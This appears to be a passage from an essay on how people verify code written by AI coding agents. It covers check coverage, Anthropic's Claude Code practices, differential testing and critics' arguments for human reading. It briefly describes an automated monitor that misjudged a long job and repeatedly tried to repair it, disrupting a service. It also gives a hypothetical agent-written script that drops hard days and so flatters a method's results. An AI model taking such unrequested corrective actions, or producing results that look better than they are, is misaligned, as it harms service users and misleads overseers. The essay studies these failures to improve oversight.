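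Ferris and Bonilla looked for gaps by comparing the project's existing checks with four outside lists of security risks and legal requirements. The checks addressed 69 of 84 items, or 82.1%. This percentage is closer to code coverage than to a detection rate, because a check can address an item and still miss a violation of it.

In the most damaging incident, a monitor misclassified a long job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service. An unreliable check is much less dangerous if it can only raise an alarm. Ferris and Bonilla therefore recommend limiting what a check can do on its own, confirming that it ran, and confirming that it measures the intended outcome.

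The study has no comparison project, so it can't show that the operator's controls reduced the number of faults. The builder and the reviewing agents also used models from the same family, so they may have missed the same kinds of faults.

### Whether people need to read the code

The operator could not read the code, but some experts who can now choose not to. The best-known example is Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its development at Anthropic. Shibu (2026), in *The Man Behind Anthropic's Claude Code Hasn't Written a Line of Code*, reports that he gives his agents detailed briefs on the outcome he wants and the constraints they must respect, then reviews summaries of their changes. He sometimes has thousands of agents at work, far too many for one person to check all their code line by line.

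Cherny called verification "probably the single most important thing that people do not get right" in an interview quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic's Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important*. He described asking Claude to rewrite Anthropic's desktop app in another programming language. Claude had to run the old app, take screenshots, compare them pixel by pixel with the new version, and continue until it was done.

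Comparing screenshots of the new app with the old one is differential testing, with the old app as the oracle. The task suits this method unusually well because the required behaviour already exists. But a screenshot can't show whether the new app saves a file correctly or recovers from a lost connection. The comparison also covers only the screens that the agent opens, so it could miss an error on a rarely used settings page. It can't be used for new features, because they have no old version to compare with.

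Cherny's colleagues work in a similar way. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's code, and Anthropic says that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of it. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, though these don't amount to fifty independent checks. The team acknowledges that it still lacks one of the controls it wants.

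All of this still leaves a role for people. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to the software development life cycle, tells companies to keep humans in the loop and describes planning, review, testing and deployment as work that still runs at human speed. Cherny wants people to spend their time improving the specification and the checks, while his critics want them to understand the code as well.

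The critics mainly argue that a loop of automated checks and revisions removes only the errors that the checks reveal. Suppose an agent writes a script to compare two weather-forecasting methods, and the script leaves out any day on which a method gave no forecast. A method that gives no forecast on difficult days will look better than it is. The tests pass because the script runs and calculates averages correctly, so further iteration won't fix the error. People are also more likely to investigate a disappointing result than a welcome one, so errors that produce welcome results tend to survive.

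They add that no specification of real software is complete. Programmers discover many requirements only while writing the code, when they have to decide, for instance, what to do about a missing value. If an agent makes these decisions and nobody reads them, the people responsible may never learn that there was a choice. Tests based on the specification can't check requirements it leaves out.

The main argument is right for a fixed set of signals. The revision loop that Liang and colleagues studied never revised faulty programs that had already passed their visible tests. But when a program failed a visible test, the model often repaired related faults too, so iteration can remove more faults than the argument implies. A team can also change the signals, for example by adding differential or property-based tests.

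Many errors leave visible evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of several multi-agent systems, and in 72% of them the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Claude did the annotation, few of the tasks were about code, and the sample left out successful runs, where agents may have used such evidence well. The result still suggests that some loops need to respond better to the signals they have, which neither side of this dispute emphasises.

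The critics' conclusion that people should therefore read the code needs separate evidence. Human readers also miss faults, and experienced reviewers caught fewer planted faults than the critic model that McAleese and colleagues studied. Reading may be most useful for noticing decisions that the specification left open, but none of the studies described here measures that benefit.

To find out what careful reading adds to its automated checks, a team can have people read a random sample of accepted programs and count how many contain a fault the checks missed. If they find none in 300 programs, the same kind of reading would probably find faults in fewer than 1% of all accepted programs. Among 10,000 programs, that could still mean up to 100 with faults, which might be acceptable in an internal reporting tool but not in software that moves money.
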